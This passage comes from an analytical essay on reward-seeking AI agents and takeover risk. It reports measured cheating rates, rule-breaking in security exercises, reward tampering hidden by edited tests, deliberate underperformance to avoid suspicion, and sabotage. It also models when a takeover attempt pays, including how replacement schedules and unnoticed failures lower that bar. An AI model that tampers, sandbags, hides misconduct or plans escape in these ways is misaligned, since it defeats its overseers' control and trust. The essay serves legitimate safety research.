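With ten kinds of task, the specific skills get far more practice and will probably earn more reward, but with 10,000 kinds, each skill gets hardly any practice. *Physics of RL*, the earlier toy model of the same effect, plots the number of kinds of task against how rare reward-seeking is at the start. On logarithmic axes, the boundary between the region where specific skills earn more and the region where reward-seeking does is almost a straight line. So if reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, multiplying the number of kinds of task by some fixed factor roughly makes up for it.

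A commenter on *Physics of RL* suggested another advantage. A model that thinks explicitly about reward may be quicker to find strategies that earn it, even if its first attempts are poor.

But variety alone does not favour reward-seeking over honest service, because working out what the user wants is just as general a strategy and gets just as much practice. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where graders make mistakes, as in the games with glitches. On this reasoning, varied training removes narrow habits, and the quality of the graders influences which general strategy replaces them.

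The o3 result fits the prediction but does not test it, because the versions of o3 differed in how long they were trained, not in how varied their training was. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model with equal computing power, one on a few kinds of task and the other on many, and compare their grader gaps.

### How often current agents cheat

Several groups now measure how often finished AI products cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). The table combines rates from Gray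 Swan's page with others from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
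| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These developers routinely use reinforcement learning, so it does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating. Google's models alone range from 8% to 63%, so how a developer trains a particular model evidently makes a large difference.

The rates are weak evidence of motive. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent may have wanted a high score, or it may just have been careless and in a hurry to finish. A low rate is ambiguous too, because a model that wanted to please its grader would behave well in a test of cheating if it recognised the test. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seekers to do well on such evaluations for this reason.

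Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) give a better idea of whether the models know what they are doing. AISI ran cybersecurity exercises with explicit rules and counted any action that broke a rule or went outside the permitted scope as cheating. It did not prompt any model to cheat. An automated monitor read each model's reasoning and actions but may have missed some cases, so AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

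Some of the models understood the rules they broke. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Both models put finishing the exercise ahead of following the rules. Either a wish for a high score or a strong habit of finishing tasks would produce this behaviour.

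### From exploited tests to tampering and sabotage

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether a model that learns to exploit its tests might go on to tamper with its reward. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could exploit in increasingly serious ways, beginning with flattery, and then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. In 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 700, it rewrote the code to raise its reward, and in seven of those it also altered tests to hide the change. Nobody had trained it to do either. Because the model was much weaker than today's and rarely tampered, the study is mainly an early sign that tampering can develop from milder cheating.

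In later work with more realistic training, researchers at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real tasks from the company's production training. It learned to cheat, as they expected. It also pretended to be better aligned than it was, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code, including the code for the study. InternetUA mentions another Anthropic study, from August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct.

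The sabotage study may not support the takeover argument, because one of the remedies points to an explanation other than reward-seeking. IBTimes UK headlined its report on the study *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. According to that report, telling the model that cheating was acceptable almost eliminated the blatant misconduct, and Anthropic now uses this technique, called inoculation prompting, in training Claude.

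Permission to cheat does not make cheating any less rewarding, so if the model had sabotaged code because it wanted reward, there is no clear reason why permission should have stopped the sabotage. A more natural explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions comes to break rules in general, and that permission removes the association between cheating and rule-breaking. Sabotage for this reason is still dangerous, but it fits the broader worry about agents with other bad goals better than the worry about an agent protecting its recorded reward. Permission is also an incomplete remedy, since Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which models trained this way still generalised badly.

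Agents that break into a scorer come closer to the behaviour in the takeover argument, because they target the reward channel. This is illicit maximisation, though on the scale of a single test. In METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal tests it was not supposed to see. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to be trying mainly to understand how a scorer worked.

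### How far ahead the models look

There is very strong evidence that trained models exploit flawed tests, and fairly good evidence that some of them, at least in coding and before safety training, want a high score from whatever grades the task. None of these experiments establishes that a model wants reward over a long horizon. Showing that would require offering a model more reward later in exchange for failing a task now, which the o3 tests did not do.

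One incident looks like a step in that direction. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, as Højmark and colleagues describe it, the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But the model could have lost its score on that task if it had been caught, so a model aiming only for a high score on that task might have done the same.

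The o3 study also doesn't show why a model wants to please its grader. A schemer would follow the grader's preferences too, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count it as a reward-seeker. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* says that current models probably try to please the grader with no further purpose. That would be reassuring about hidden plans, but it wouldn't tell us what such a model does when it sees no sign of a grader. A motive also doesn't have to be part of a long-term goal. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a "motivation" can be as small as wanting every opening bracket in code to have a closing one.

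A short horizon protects people only as long as episodes stay short. Suppose the agent that earns 0.8 a day cares only about the current episode, which is a 100-day research project. It gets 80 by working, 10 by tampering if the operators unplug it on day ten, and 100 by tampering if nobody can unplug it. It would prefer the last outcome even without caring about anything beyond the project, and companies want agents that can take on longer tasks.

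## How reliable a plan must be before attempting it pays

For the agent with the 100-day project, a successful takeover is worth 100, continuing to work is worth 80, and a failed takeover is worth 10. The agent prefers a successful takeover to working, but an attempt may fail. With a 50% chance of success, an attempt is worth 55 on average, so the agent does better to keep working. With a 90% chance, an attempt is worth 91 on average, which is better than working. The two options are equally good when the chance of success is 7 in 9, or about 78%, which is this agent's reliability threshold.

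### Deriving the threshold

The same comparison works for any reward maximiser. It involves five quantities, all of them the agent's own estimates:

- q is the chance that the attempt succeeds.
- W is the total reward if it succeeds.
- F is the total reward if it fails.
- K is the reward the agent gives up to make the attempt, whether or not it succeeds.
- V is the compliance value.

The agent attempts takeover if

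qW + (1 − q)F − K > V

and solving for q gives

q > (V + K − F) ÷ (W − F)

The right-hand side is the reliability threshold. V, W, F and K are all measured in reward and correspond to satisfaction, ambition, failure aversion and inhibition in Carlsmith's framework.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.9 a step for its work, would get 1 a step after a takeover, and would get nothing after a failed attempt. Suppose also that making the attempt doesn't reduce its reward, and that the discount factor γ is 0.999. A steady reward of 1 a step then has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), or 1,000. So the value of a successful takeover (W) is 1,000 and the value of continuing to work (V) is 900. The threshold is V/W, or 0.90.

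The discount factor γ does not affect this result. If γ is 0.99, the two totals are 100 and 90, and if it is 0.9999, they are 10,000 and 9,000. The ratio is always 0.9. So when an attempt carries no penalty, delay or risk of shutdown, a far-sighted agent needs just as reliable a plan as a short-sighted one.

The chance of success an agent needs depends heavily on how much reward it already earns. An agent that earns 0.99 a step needs a 99% chance, while one that does badly at its tasks and earns 0.3 needs only 30%. If reward has no upper limit and the agent could give itself a million a step after taking over, a chance of one in a million is enough. The threshold rises if the attempt itself uses up reward. If it uses up 50 units, the agent that earns 0.9 needs a 95% chance.

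The example also assumes that a failed attempt always ends the agent's reward. If nobody notices the failure, the agent can go back to work as if nothing had happened, and the threshold is much lower:

| Share of failed attempts that people notice | Average reward after failing | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.90 |
| Half | 450 | 0.82 |
| One in ten | 810 | 0.47 |
| One in a hundred | 891 | 0.08 |

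These figures even leave out the chance to try again after an unnoticed failure. Good monitoring therefore deters an agent even from plans it would not stop, because the agent loses more if they fail.

### Shutdown risk and delay

An agent that behaves perfectly may still lose its reward, for instance because a newer model replaces it. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance at each step that people shut down the working agent for reasons unrelated to its conduct. To collect the reward due t steps from now, it has to survive t steps, so the compliance value is

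V = 0.9 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − p))

where p is the risk of shutdown per step. With γ at 0.999 and p at 0.001, V falls from 900 to about 450. A successful takeover removes the risk and is still worth 1,000, so the threshold falls to about 0.45.

If each step is a day, a risk of 0.1% means the agent can expect to last nearly three years. An agent that expected to last six months would have a threshold of about 0.14. Companies that often replace their models therefore give a long-horizon reward maximiser a reason to attempt an unreliable takeover plan, however much reward they give it while it works.

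Delay has the opposite effect. A takeover would probably take time, and the agent might receive no reward until it was over. If a successful takeover starts to yield reward only after 100 steps, W is multiplied by γ^100. With γ at 0.99, W falls from 100 to 37, while honest work yields 90. The agent would then do better with honest work even if the takeover were certain to succeed.

The table gives the threshold for the agent that earns 0.9 a step, with each complication alone and with both together.

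| Discount factor | No risk, no delay | 0.1% shutdown risk | 100-step delay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | No plan is good enough | No plan is good enough |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.08 |

So the takeover argument needs the agent to have a long horizon, because that makes a takeover worth waiting for and means that even a small risk of shutdown significantly lowers the reward the agent can expect. This is more specific than saying that far-sighted agents want more reward. An agent with a long horizon that already receives high reward in a secure position still needs a very reliable plan before a takeover is worth attempting.

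### Acting now or waiting

An agent that could attempt takeover today could usually also attempt it tomorrow, perhaps with better odds. Suppose failing pays nothing and the attempt is free. Let q₁ be the chance of success now, q₂ the chance at the next step, and p the chance that people replace the agent in between. Working for one more step and then attempting takeover is better than attempting it now if

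0.9 + γ(1 − p)q₂W > q₁W

Suppose the chance of success now is 60%, W is 1,000 and γ is 0.999. If the risk of replacement is 0.1%, waiting is better as long as the chance of success rises to just over 60.03% by the next step. If the risk is 5%, the chance has to rise to about 63%. An agent that is certain to be replaced by the next step gets a reward of only 0.9 by waiting, so it should attempt any plan with a chance of success above about one in 1,100.

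An agent that looks only one step ahead can misjudge whether to wait if its chance of success will rise suddenly, for example when it gains access to a new data centre. Suppose that chance will jump from 60% to 90% in 100 steps. Acting now is worth 600, while waiting is worth about 818 at the lower risk of replacement but only about 22 at the higher risk, because the agent would almost certainly be replaced before its chances improved.

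This quantifies the remark by Bengio and colleagues that an AI facing replacement might act on an uncertain plan. It also means that two agents with the same goal and abilities could behave very differently. An agent with a secure position and improving chances would give no warning until its plan was good, while one due for replacement next week would make a desperate attempt and probably fail. If companies were running many long-horizon reward maximisers and replacing them every few months, we would expect some desperate attempts. The absence of such attempts would be only weak evidence that companies were not running such agents, since an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of success would not try even on its last day.

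A scenario in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* seems to contradict this reasoning. In March 2028, a misaligned model called CoCo-Q wants to dominate the future but knows it has no reasonable chance. It finds security holes in its data centre, but none would get it far enough to be worth the risk of getting caught. So it mostly does its work, quietly sabotages some safety research, and never attempts a takeover. Its successor, deployed that December, later takes over.

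CoCo-Q is about to become obsolete, so by the calculation above it should have little to lose, but it might care about what happens after it is gone. If its successor may share its goals, getting caught would make people more wary of the successor too. Carlsmith (2023) similarly argues in *Scheming AIs* that schemers might avoid all misbehaviour until they were extremely confident of getting away with it, because people who caught one could show it to others as a warning and study how its motives arose.

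An agent that wants reward only for itself has no such reason for caution, because its successor's reward is worth nothing to it. Redwood Research accepts that an AI that cares only about itself cannot count on its successors to share its goals. A successor might repay the AI for its help, but the two cannot agree on terms in advance. People can make the AI an offer now, such as money that a foundation would hold for its benefit in exchange for evidence of its misalignment. An agent with a week of reward left and almost no chance of takeover should accept a small payment if it believes people will pay.

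### An agent that cares only about the current episode

Experiments so far suggest at most that some models aim for a high score on their current task. For such an agent, both W and V include nothing after the end of the episode.

Carlsmith supposes that no takeover will be feasible for at least six months. An agent whose episode ends before then gets nothing from a takeover, so it has no reason to help with one. If revealing evidence that other AI systems are planning a takeover would earn it more reward within the episode, it has a reason to report them. A schemer with goals for the distant future would have the opposite incentive.

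Developers can also find out what such an agent would do more easily than they could with a schemer. Carlsmith proposes "honest tests", in which developers, in a controlled setting, truthfully tell an agent that they will reward it for behaving badly. An agent that wants only reward in this episode should accept the offer, since it has no later plans to protect. A schemer might refuse because it hopes to gain far more power later.

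An agent that would report a real plot for reward might also invent one, so people would have to check its reports. The plotters might also offer it more reward than people do. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* warns that rival AI systems or people could win over an AI whose wants are easily satisfied. An agent with no interest in ruling the world might still help another agent take over if the other agent could raise its score today.

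Longer episodes weaken the protection. Suppose again that the agent earns 0.9 a step for work and 1 a step after a takeover that takes 100 steps, and that it counts every step of the episode equally. In an episode of N steps, the threshold is

0.9N ÷ (N − 100)

In an episode of 1,000 steps, even a plan that is certain to succeed only breaks even with honest work. The threshold is about 0.95 with 2,000 steps and about 0.91 with 10,000. At this rate of reward, an episode has to be more than ten times as long as the takeover before an attempt can be worthwhile. If a takeover took six months, the episode would have to last more than five years. But a faster agent, or one that could build on other agents' work, might take over in far less time.

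An episode can also last longer for the agent than its developers intended. Suppose the reward for each finished episode stays in a database, and developers sometimes go back and correct it. Training might then produce a model that wants nobody ever to change the recorded reward, which would give it a reason to guard the database forever. Carlsmith advises caution about editing past rewards because he considers this model close to one that seeks reward only within the episode, though not strictly an example of one.

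### A formal model in which takeover always succeeds

A paper from January 2026, Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, reaches a more alarming conclusion from similar mathematics. In the model, an AI earns 1 unit of reward at each step while people remain in control, but at each step there is a probability p that they shut it down for good. It can instead "confront" them, which means taking over. It then pays a one-off cost K, misses that step's reward, and earns 1 unit at every later step with no risk of shutdown. Confrontation is better if

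γ ÷ (1 − γ) − K > 1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − p))

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, cooperating is worth about 50 units of reward. Confronting people means missing one step's reward, and is worth 99 units minus any other loss it causes. The AI therefore confronts people if that other loss is less than 48.75 units. With γ at 0.9 and a 10% risk, the limit is about 3.7 units. With γ at 0.5, the AI would not confront people even if doing so caused no other loss and the risk of shutdown were 50% per step, because it discounts future reward too heavily to miss one step's reward. If confrontation causes no other loss, the AI needs a γ above 1/(1 + √p) to choose it, where p is the risk of shutdown per step. This threshold is about 0.91 when the risk is 1%.

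Saklakov concludes that, without strong alignment or outside controls, a powerful AI with long-term goals will confront people by default. But the model assumes that every takeover succeeds. In one of Saklakov's examples, the discount factor γ is 0.99, the risk of shutdown is 1% and confrontation has a cost of 1. The AI gains about 48 units by confronting people, because a successful takeover yields 99 units before the cost is subtracted. If the takeover has only a chance q of succeeding, and failure yields no reward, the 99 becomes 99q. The AI then needs a chance of success of about 52% to gain from trying. With a chance of 40%, it would expect to lose nearly 12 units.

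The model also leaves out a reason to take over. In the model, the AI earns the same reward per step after a takeover as before, so it gains only protection from shutdown. If people never shut it down, it never confronts them. The agents in Cohen's argument would also take over to raise their reward to the maximum. If the AI earned 0.9 per step by cooperating and 1 after a takeover, the threshold in the same example would fall from 52% to about 47%. The two omissions bias the model in opposite directions, but with these numbers the chance of failure matters much more.

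In this model, success is certain and the cost never changes, so an AI either confronts people immediately or never does. Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if waiting could improve the AI's chances or lower the cost.

Saklakov then models the AI and the people in charge of it as players in a game. Stable peace is possible only if confronting people would leave the AI worse off. If both sides know it would not, the people do best to shut the AI down first. Assuming certain success makes this condition for peace look harder to meet than it is, because an AI with a moderate chance of success would often be worse off fighting, even if it had no concern for people. Saklakov briefly allows for this, noting that strong enough institutional controls could make confrontation a bad choice for the AI.

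The game does show a real danger, which is that nervous people who start shutting down well-behaved agents give the remaining ones more reason to attempt a takeover. In the example with γ at 0.99, raising the risk of shutdown from 1% to 10% per step cuts the value of cooperating from about 50 units to 9. If the attempt itself doesn't reduce the agent's reward, the chance of success a plan needs drops from 51% to 9%. Shutting down only agents caught misbehaving does not have this effect, because it lowers the value of a failed attempt without changing the value of cooperating.

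### Agents that dislike risk

A reward maximiser cares only about its average total reward, so a 50% chance of 1,000 and otherwise nothing is as good to it as a certain 500. Most people would take the certain 500. An agent with the same preference is not strictly a reward maximiser, but it might still want reward and might still take over.

Suppose the agent's satisfaction with a total reward of R is

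1 − e^(−R/100)

The first 100 units take the agent 63% of the way to complete satisfaction, and 900 units take it 99.99% of the way. If it earns 0.9 a step, with γ at 0.999 and no risk of shutdown, it already expects 900 units from honest work. A successful takeover would add almost nothing, so its threshold rises from 0.90 to about 0.9999. With a 0.1% risk of shutdown per step, the threshold rises from 0.45 to about 0.89, because the agent has usually collected enough to be nearly satisfied before a shutdown comes.

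Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that companies train their systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, and then pay them. If a misaligned AI had a 50% chance of taking over the universe and wanted as many resources as possible on average, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to stop it from trying. If instead its satisfaction with a wealth of w dollars were 1 − e^(−0.01w), an offer of about $394 would be enough, even if it thought there was only a 51% chance that people would pay. If the AI discounted future payments at 10% a year, that would be equivalent to about 10 cents a day.

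The payment can be this small because $394 already brings the AI close to complete satisfaction. Its choice then depends mostly on which option is more likely to give it anything at all, so its reliability threshold is roughly the probability it assigns to people keeping their promise.

A much milder risk aversion would also work. Forethought describes an AI that is almost indifferent between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001. In the same situation, it would need an offer of about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which a company might well pay for a superintelligent system's work. But an extremely risk-averse AI might steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of waiting for a larger but less certain payment.

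Risk aversion cannot deter an AI that is more confident that a takeover would succeed than that it would be paid. Forethought accepts this and hopes that earlier, weaker systems could help make later ones safe. An ambitious AI might also fake risk aversion in training and stop once it had a good opportunity to take over.

Even a sincere aversion to risk might not carry over from small bets to an attempt at takeover. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) used several methods to make Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, avoid risk when the stakes were low, then tested whether it still did so when the stakes were astronomically high. According to Forethought, the aversion carried over substantially but imperfectly. That is encouraging, but a small model answering questions about enormous bets is in a very different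 position from an agent that could take over.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter also objected that if AI systems no longer make risky attempts that fail, people lose the warnings those failures would have given, and the first attempt may come when nobody can stop it. The reply was that an AI could accept payment for showing convincing evidence of its own misalignment, which would warn people without the damage. This works only if the AI trusts the offer enough to reveal itself.

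### Goals that are easy to satisfy

Some agents may want things that take very few resources to provide. Redwood Research's essay on cheap preferences discusses Alex, an AI from a scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Alex wants reward and sometimes deceives its developers to get it. As in Byrnes's argument, punishment only teaches it to avoid getting caught, and it eventually becomes confident enough to take over.

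Redwood Research suggests that developers could simply give Alex nearly all the reward it wants, provided they do not catch it undermining their control, plus a small bonus for good work. Suppose they find by experiment that Alex would not give up a certain reward of 1 for any gamble with more than a 1% chance of 0. It should then attempt takeover only if

chance of success > 0.99 × chance that developers keep their promise

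If Alex is 95% sure that they will keep paying, its threshold is about 0.94.

Raising the reward works best for an agent that cares about each task separately. A long-horizon agent also needs to know that the reward will continue. For the agent with γ at 0.999 and a 0.1% risk of shutdown per step, raising the reward from 0.9 to 0.99 lifts the threshold only from 0.45 to about 0.50. Promising to continue that reward after the agent retires would lift the threshold to 0.99, if the agent fully believed the promise. The reward is easy to provide because it is a number in a computer, but an agent might reasonably doubt that a company will still be providing it decades from now.

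The reward must also stop if the agent attempts a takeover. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests that if an AI's wants are extremely easy to satisfy, it may be wrong to satisfy them only on condition of good behaviour. But an agent that gets 0.99 a step whatever it does loses nothing by failing, so V and F are equal, and the threshold is zero if the attempt itself loses the agent no reward. Unconditional generosity might still make the agent trust people more, but it would not deter a strict reward maximiser that could gain even slightly by winning.

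It may be hard to find out what an AI wants. Redwood Research describes an informal trial in which Claude Opus 4.6 could choose between a donation to charity and a gamble that might get it whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model generally denied having preferences of its own. That answer might be accurate, or the model might have thought admitting to preferences would look bad.

An AI may also want several things, only some of which are easy to satisfy. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% a desire for power. Once its easily satisfied wants are met, the desire for power has more influence over what it does, though the AI would still lose what it is being given if it got caught. Redwood Research also doubts that a vastly superintelligent AI would stay content under human control unless it was mostly aligned. Bengio and colleagues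 similarly expect any bargain with a self-preserving AI to last only until it is able to take over.

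## Whether an agent could find such a plan, know that it works and carry it out

The reliability threshold is about how good a plan looks to the agent. An agent that earns 0.9 a step and would lose everything by failing attempts takeover only if it thinks the plan has more than a 90% chance. For an agent to reach that point and then succeed, four conditions have to hold:

- A workable plan exists among the things the agent can do.
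- The agent's search finds that plan.
- The agent judges the plan's chance of success correctly, without a rehearsal.
- The agent can carry the plan through while people and other AI systems respond.

An agent can attempt a takeover even if it can't reliably judge whether its plan will work. If it overrates a bad plan, it will try and probably fail, perhaps doing great damage. It will keep doing its assigned work if it underrates a good one. Overconfidence therefore makes attempts more likely but each attempt less likely to succeed.

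### Whether a workable plan exists

Two of Cohen and colleagues' assumptions cover most of this question. The first is that an agent can probably achieve any feat that no theoretical argument could rule out, and the second is that the better player probably wins any winnable game.

The assumption about feats is only plausible for an agent with many possible actions. An agent that can only make chess moves, for example, can't use them to seize a power station. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, an explainer on the 2022 paper, excludes AI systems restricted to simple actions for this reason, but adds that internet access could make many complex actions possible. An agent that writes 100-word messages from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can send 10⁴⁰⁰ different messages, and nobody could rule out that one of them would achieve its goal.

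But a plan that would work can exist without the agent knowing which plan it is. Suppose a safe has a six-digit combination and locks for good after one wrong try. One of the million combinations opens it, and the agent could enter that one, but if it doesn't know the combination, its chance of success is at most one in a million. A reward maximiser compares plans by the reward it expects from them, given what it knows, so it needs a plan that works in most of the situations it might be in. The assumption about feats makes it plausible that some sequence of actions would lead to takeover, but gives much less reason to think that the agent has a plan it could rely on. The agent could improve its chances by learning more first, as a thief might watch the owner open the safe.

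The assumption about games has a similar gap. Towards AI compares beating such an agent to beating AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, at Go. AlphaGo had the complete, fixed rules of the game programmed in, started each game on roughly equal terms, and had trained on an enormous number of games. An agent attempting takeover would have none of these advantages. People would start with control of the power stations, the data centres, the armed forces and a supply of other AI systems.

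The agent would also probably get only one game. Suppose the better player wins each hand of a card game 55% of the time. Over 1,000 hands, that player wins the majority about 99.9% of the time, but the chance of winning a single hand is still 55%. Cohen's definition of "sufficiently advanced" avoids this problem but leaves open how advanced an agent has to be. That depends on how much skill matters in this game compared with luck and starting position.

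### Planning in an unpredictable world

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that skill at long-range planning matters less than the takeover argument requires. They think the world is so unpredictable that extra intelligence helps less and less as plans reach further ahead.

In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially, which limits how far ahead an agent can plan. Suppose an agent's error about the state of the world doubles every month, and its plan fails once the error reaches 1 unit. If the agent starts with an error of a thousandth of a unit, its plan works for about ten months. Making that initial error a thousand times smaller only extends this to about twenty months.

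Barak and Edelman add that people opposing such an agent could use AI systems that have only short-term goals. These systems could, for example, write software or find security holes, while people kept the long-term decisions for themselves. The agent's opponents would then have much of the same technical skill.

But an agent does not always have to predict the future to get what it wants. A good chess player cannot foresee the position in thirty moves, but can keep choosing moves that are useful whatever the opponent does. Similarly, money, computing power and extra copies of itself would be useful to an agent in almost any future. Also, an agent that values reward far into the future may still have a short plan. Unpredictability is a serious problem for a plan that takes five years, but much less so for one that takes a week.

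A commenter on the forum version of *AI will change the world but won't take it over* objected that the essay neglects other routes to disaster, such as a schemer that performs well so that training will not change its goal. A schemer could come into widespread use without planning better than people. This explains how a dangerous agent might come to be trusted, but the agent would still have to take over at some point, and Barak and Edelman's argument applies to that step.

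The argument from reward maximisation is more about whether an agent would try to take over than about whether takeover is possible. Suppose any one of ten independent, unforeseeable events would wreck a plan, and each has a 5% chance of happening. The plan then has at most a 60% chance of success. An agent that understood this would not try if it needed a 90% chance of success, but it would if people were likely to shut it down anyway and so it needed only 45%.

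In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish what a system is capable of from how much power it has to change its surroundings. They argue that people largely control this power. Companies do not hand important decisions to an untested system, so it first has to perform well on less important work. People can also limit what the system has access to, monitor it and build in fail-safes. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. A takeover plan would probably rely on both skills.

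*AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but calls it a non sequitur to conclude that AI is therefore continuous with earlier technologies. Requiring systems to prove themselves on less important work screens out agents that are clumsy or openly badly behaved, but not the agent that Bengio and colleagues describe, which behaves well until it can escape. Limits on access would still hold that agent back, as long as they worked.

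### How searching for a plan leads to overconfidence

Suppose an agent compares 1,000 plans for taking over. Each has a 20% chance of success, but the agent doesn't know that. It estimates each plan's chance with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. About two thirds of its estimates therefore fall between 10% and 30%.

The agent then picks the plan with the highest estimate. The largest of 1,000 such errors averages about 3.24 standard deviations, or 32 points, so that plan appears to have about a 52% chance of working, though its real chance is still 20%.

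Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. The agent's estimates are not biased, but by choosing the highest one it has selected for a large error. A wider search makes the error larger:

| Plans compared | Apparent chance of the best-looking plan | Real chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 69% | 20% |

The agent that earns only 0.3 a step has a threshold of 30%, because honest work brings it 300 units of reward and a successful takeover would bring 1,000. The best-looking plan appears to have a 52% chance of success, so the agent expects 520 units from it and tries. But four out of five attempts fail, so an attempt brings only 200 units on average. The agent that earns 0.9 a step would not try, since 52% is far below its threshold. But if its errors had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, the best-looking of 1,000 plans would appear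 to have a chance of around 90%, which is about equal to its threshold.

A well-calibrated agent corrects for this by moving each estimate towards the average for plans of that kind:

corrected estimate = average + (estimate − average) × s² ÷ (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the plans' real chances and e is the standard deviation of the agent's errors. If the plans hardly differ, a high estimate is almost certainly a lucky error and the agent should ignore it. If they differ a lot, the best-looking plan probably is better than average. With errors of 10 points, 1,000 plans and a bell-shaped spread of real chances around 20%, the figures are:

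| Standard deviation of the real chances | Best-looking plan appears to have | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 52% | 20% |
| 5 points | 56% | 27% |
| 10 points | 66% | 43% |

The agent could also estimate the winning plan again from scratch. In the original example, the new estimate would average 20%, because the lucky error has no reason to recur. But neither remedy removes an error that all the estimates share. If the agent doesn't know that its operators keep a second, hidden record of everything it does, it will overrate every plan, however many times it repeats the estimates.

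Training can teach an agent to make this kind of correction if it finds out how its plans turn out. An agent that plans hundreds of software projects can learn how far the best-looking plan usually falls short of its estimate, but no agent gets that experience with takeovers. An agent could test some parts of a takeover plan separately, such as getting into a certain kind of computer. If the plan depended on five independent parts and the agent knew that each worked 98% of the time, the whole plan would have about a 90% chance of working. The agent could not safely test how people would respond once they realised what was happening, because the test would alert them.

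When many agents consider the same plan, the ones that act are likely to be those that overrate it most. Suppose 100 agents assess a plan with a 20% chance of success, and each will act if it puts the chance at 30% or more. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 16 of them will overestimate the chance enough to try. If companies run many agents that would take over given a good enough plan, we should expect the earliest attempts to be bad ones. People would then have a warning, provided the failures were not themselves disastrous. Good judgement in such agents would be dangerous, because they would avoid the plans likely to fail and still attempt those likely to succeed.

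### How long a task agents can complete

The best-known measure of how much an agent can do without help comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not the model's working time, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

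Time horizons have grown faster than many specialists expected. Early in 2026, the longest METR had measured was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the figure would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, though the uncertainty range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

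METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a working year in about 20 months.

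Most of the agents in the threshold calculations need a chance of success well above 50%. Suppose a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. It would have a 90% chance of success only on tasks of about six hours, and a 99% chance on tasks of about 35 minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks to measure one, but it expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend.

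However, real failures are not spread so evenly. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of a little over two hours did on tasks of about that length. It succeeded every time on around a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent could build a far more reliable plan than its average success rate suggests if it used only tasks it always succeeds at, but it would again need good judgement about its own chances to identify those tasks beforehand.

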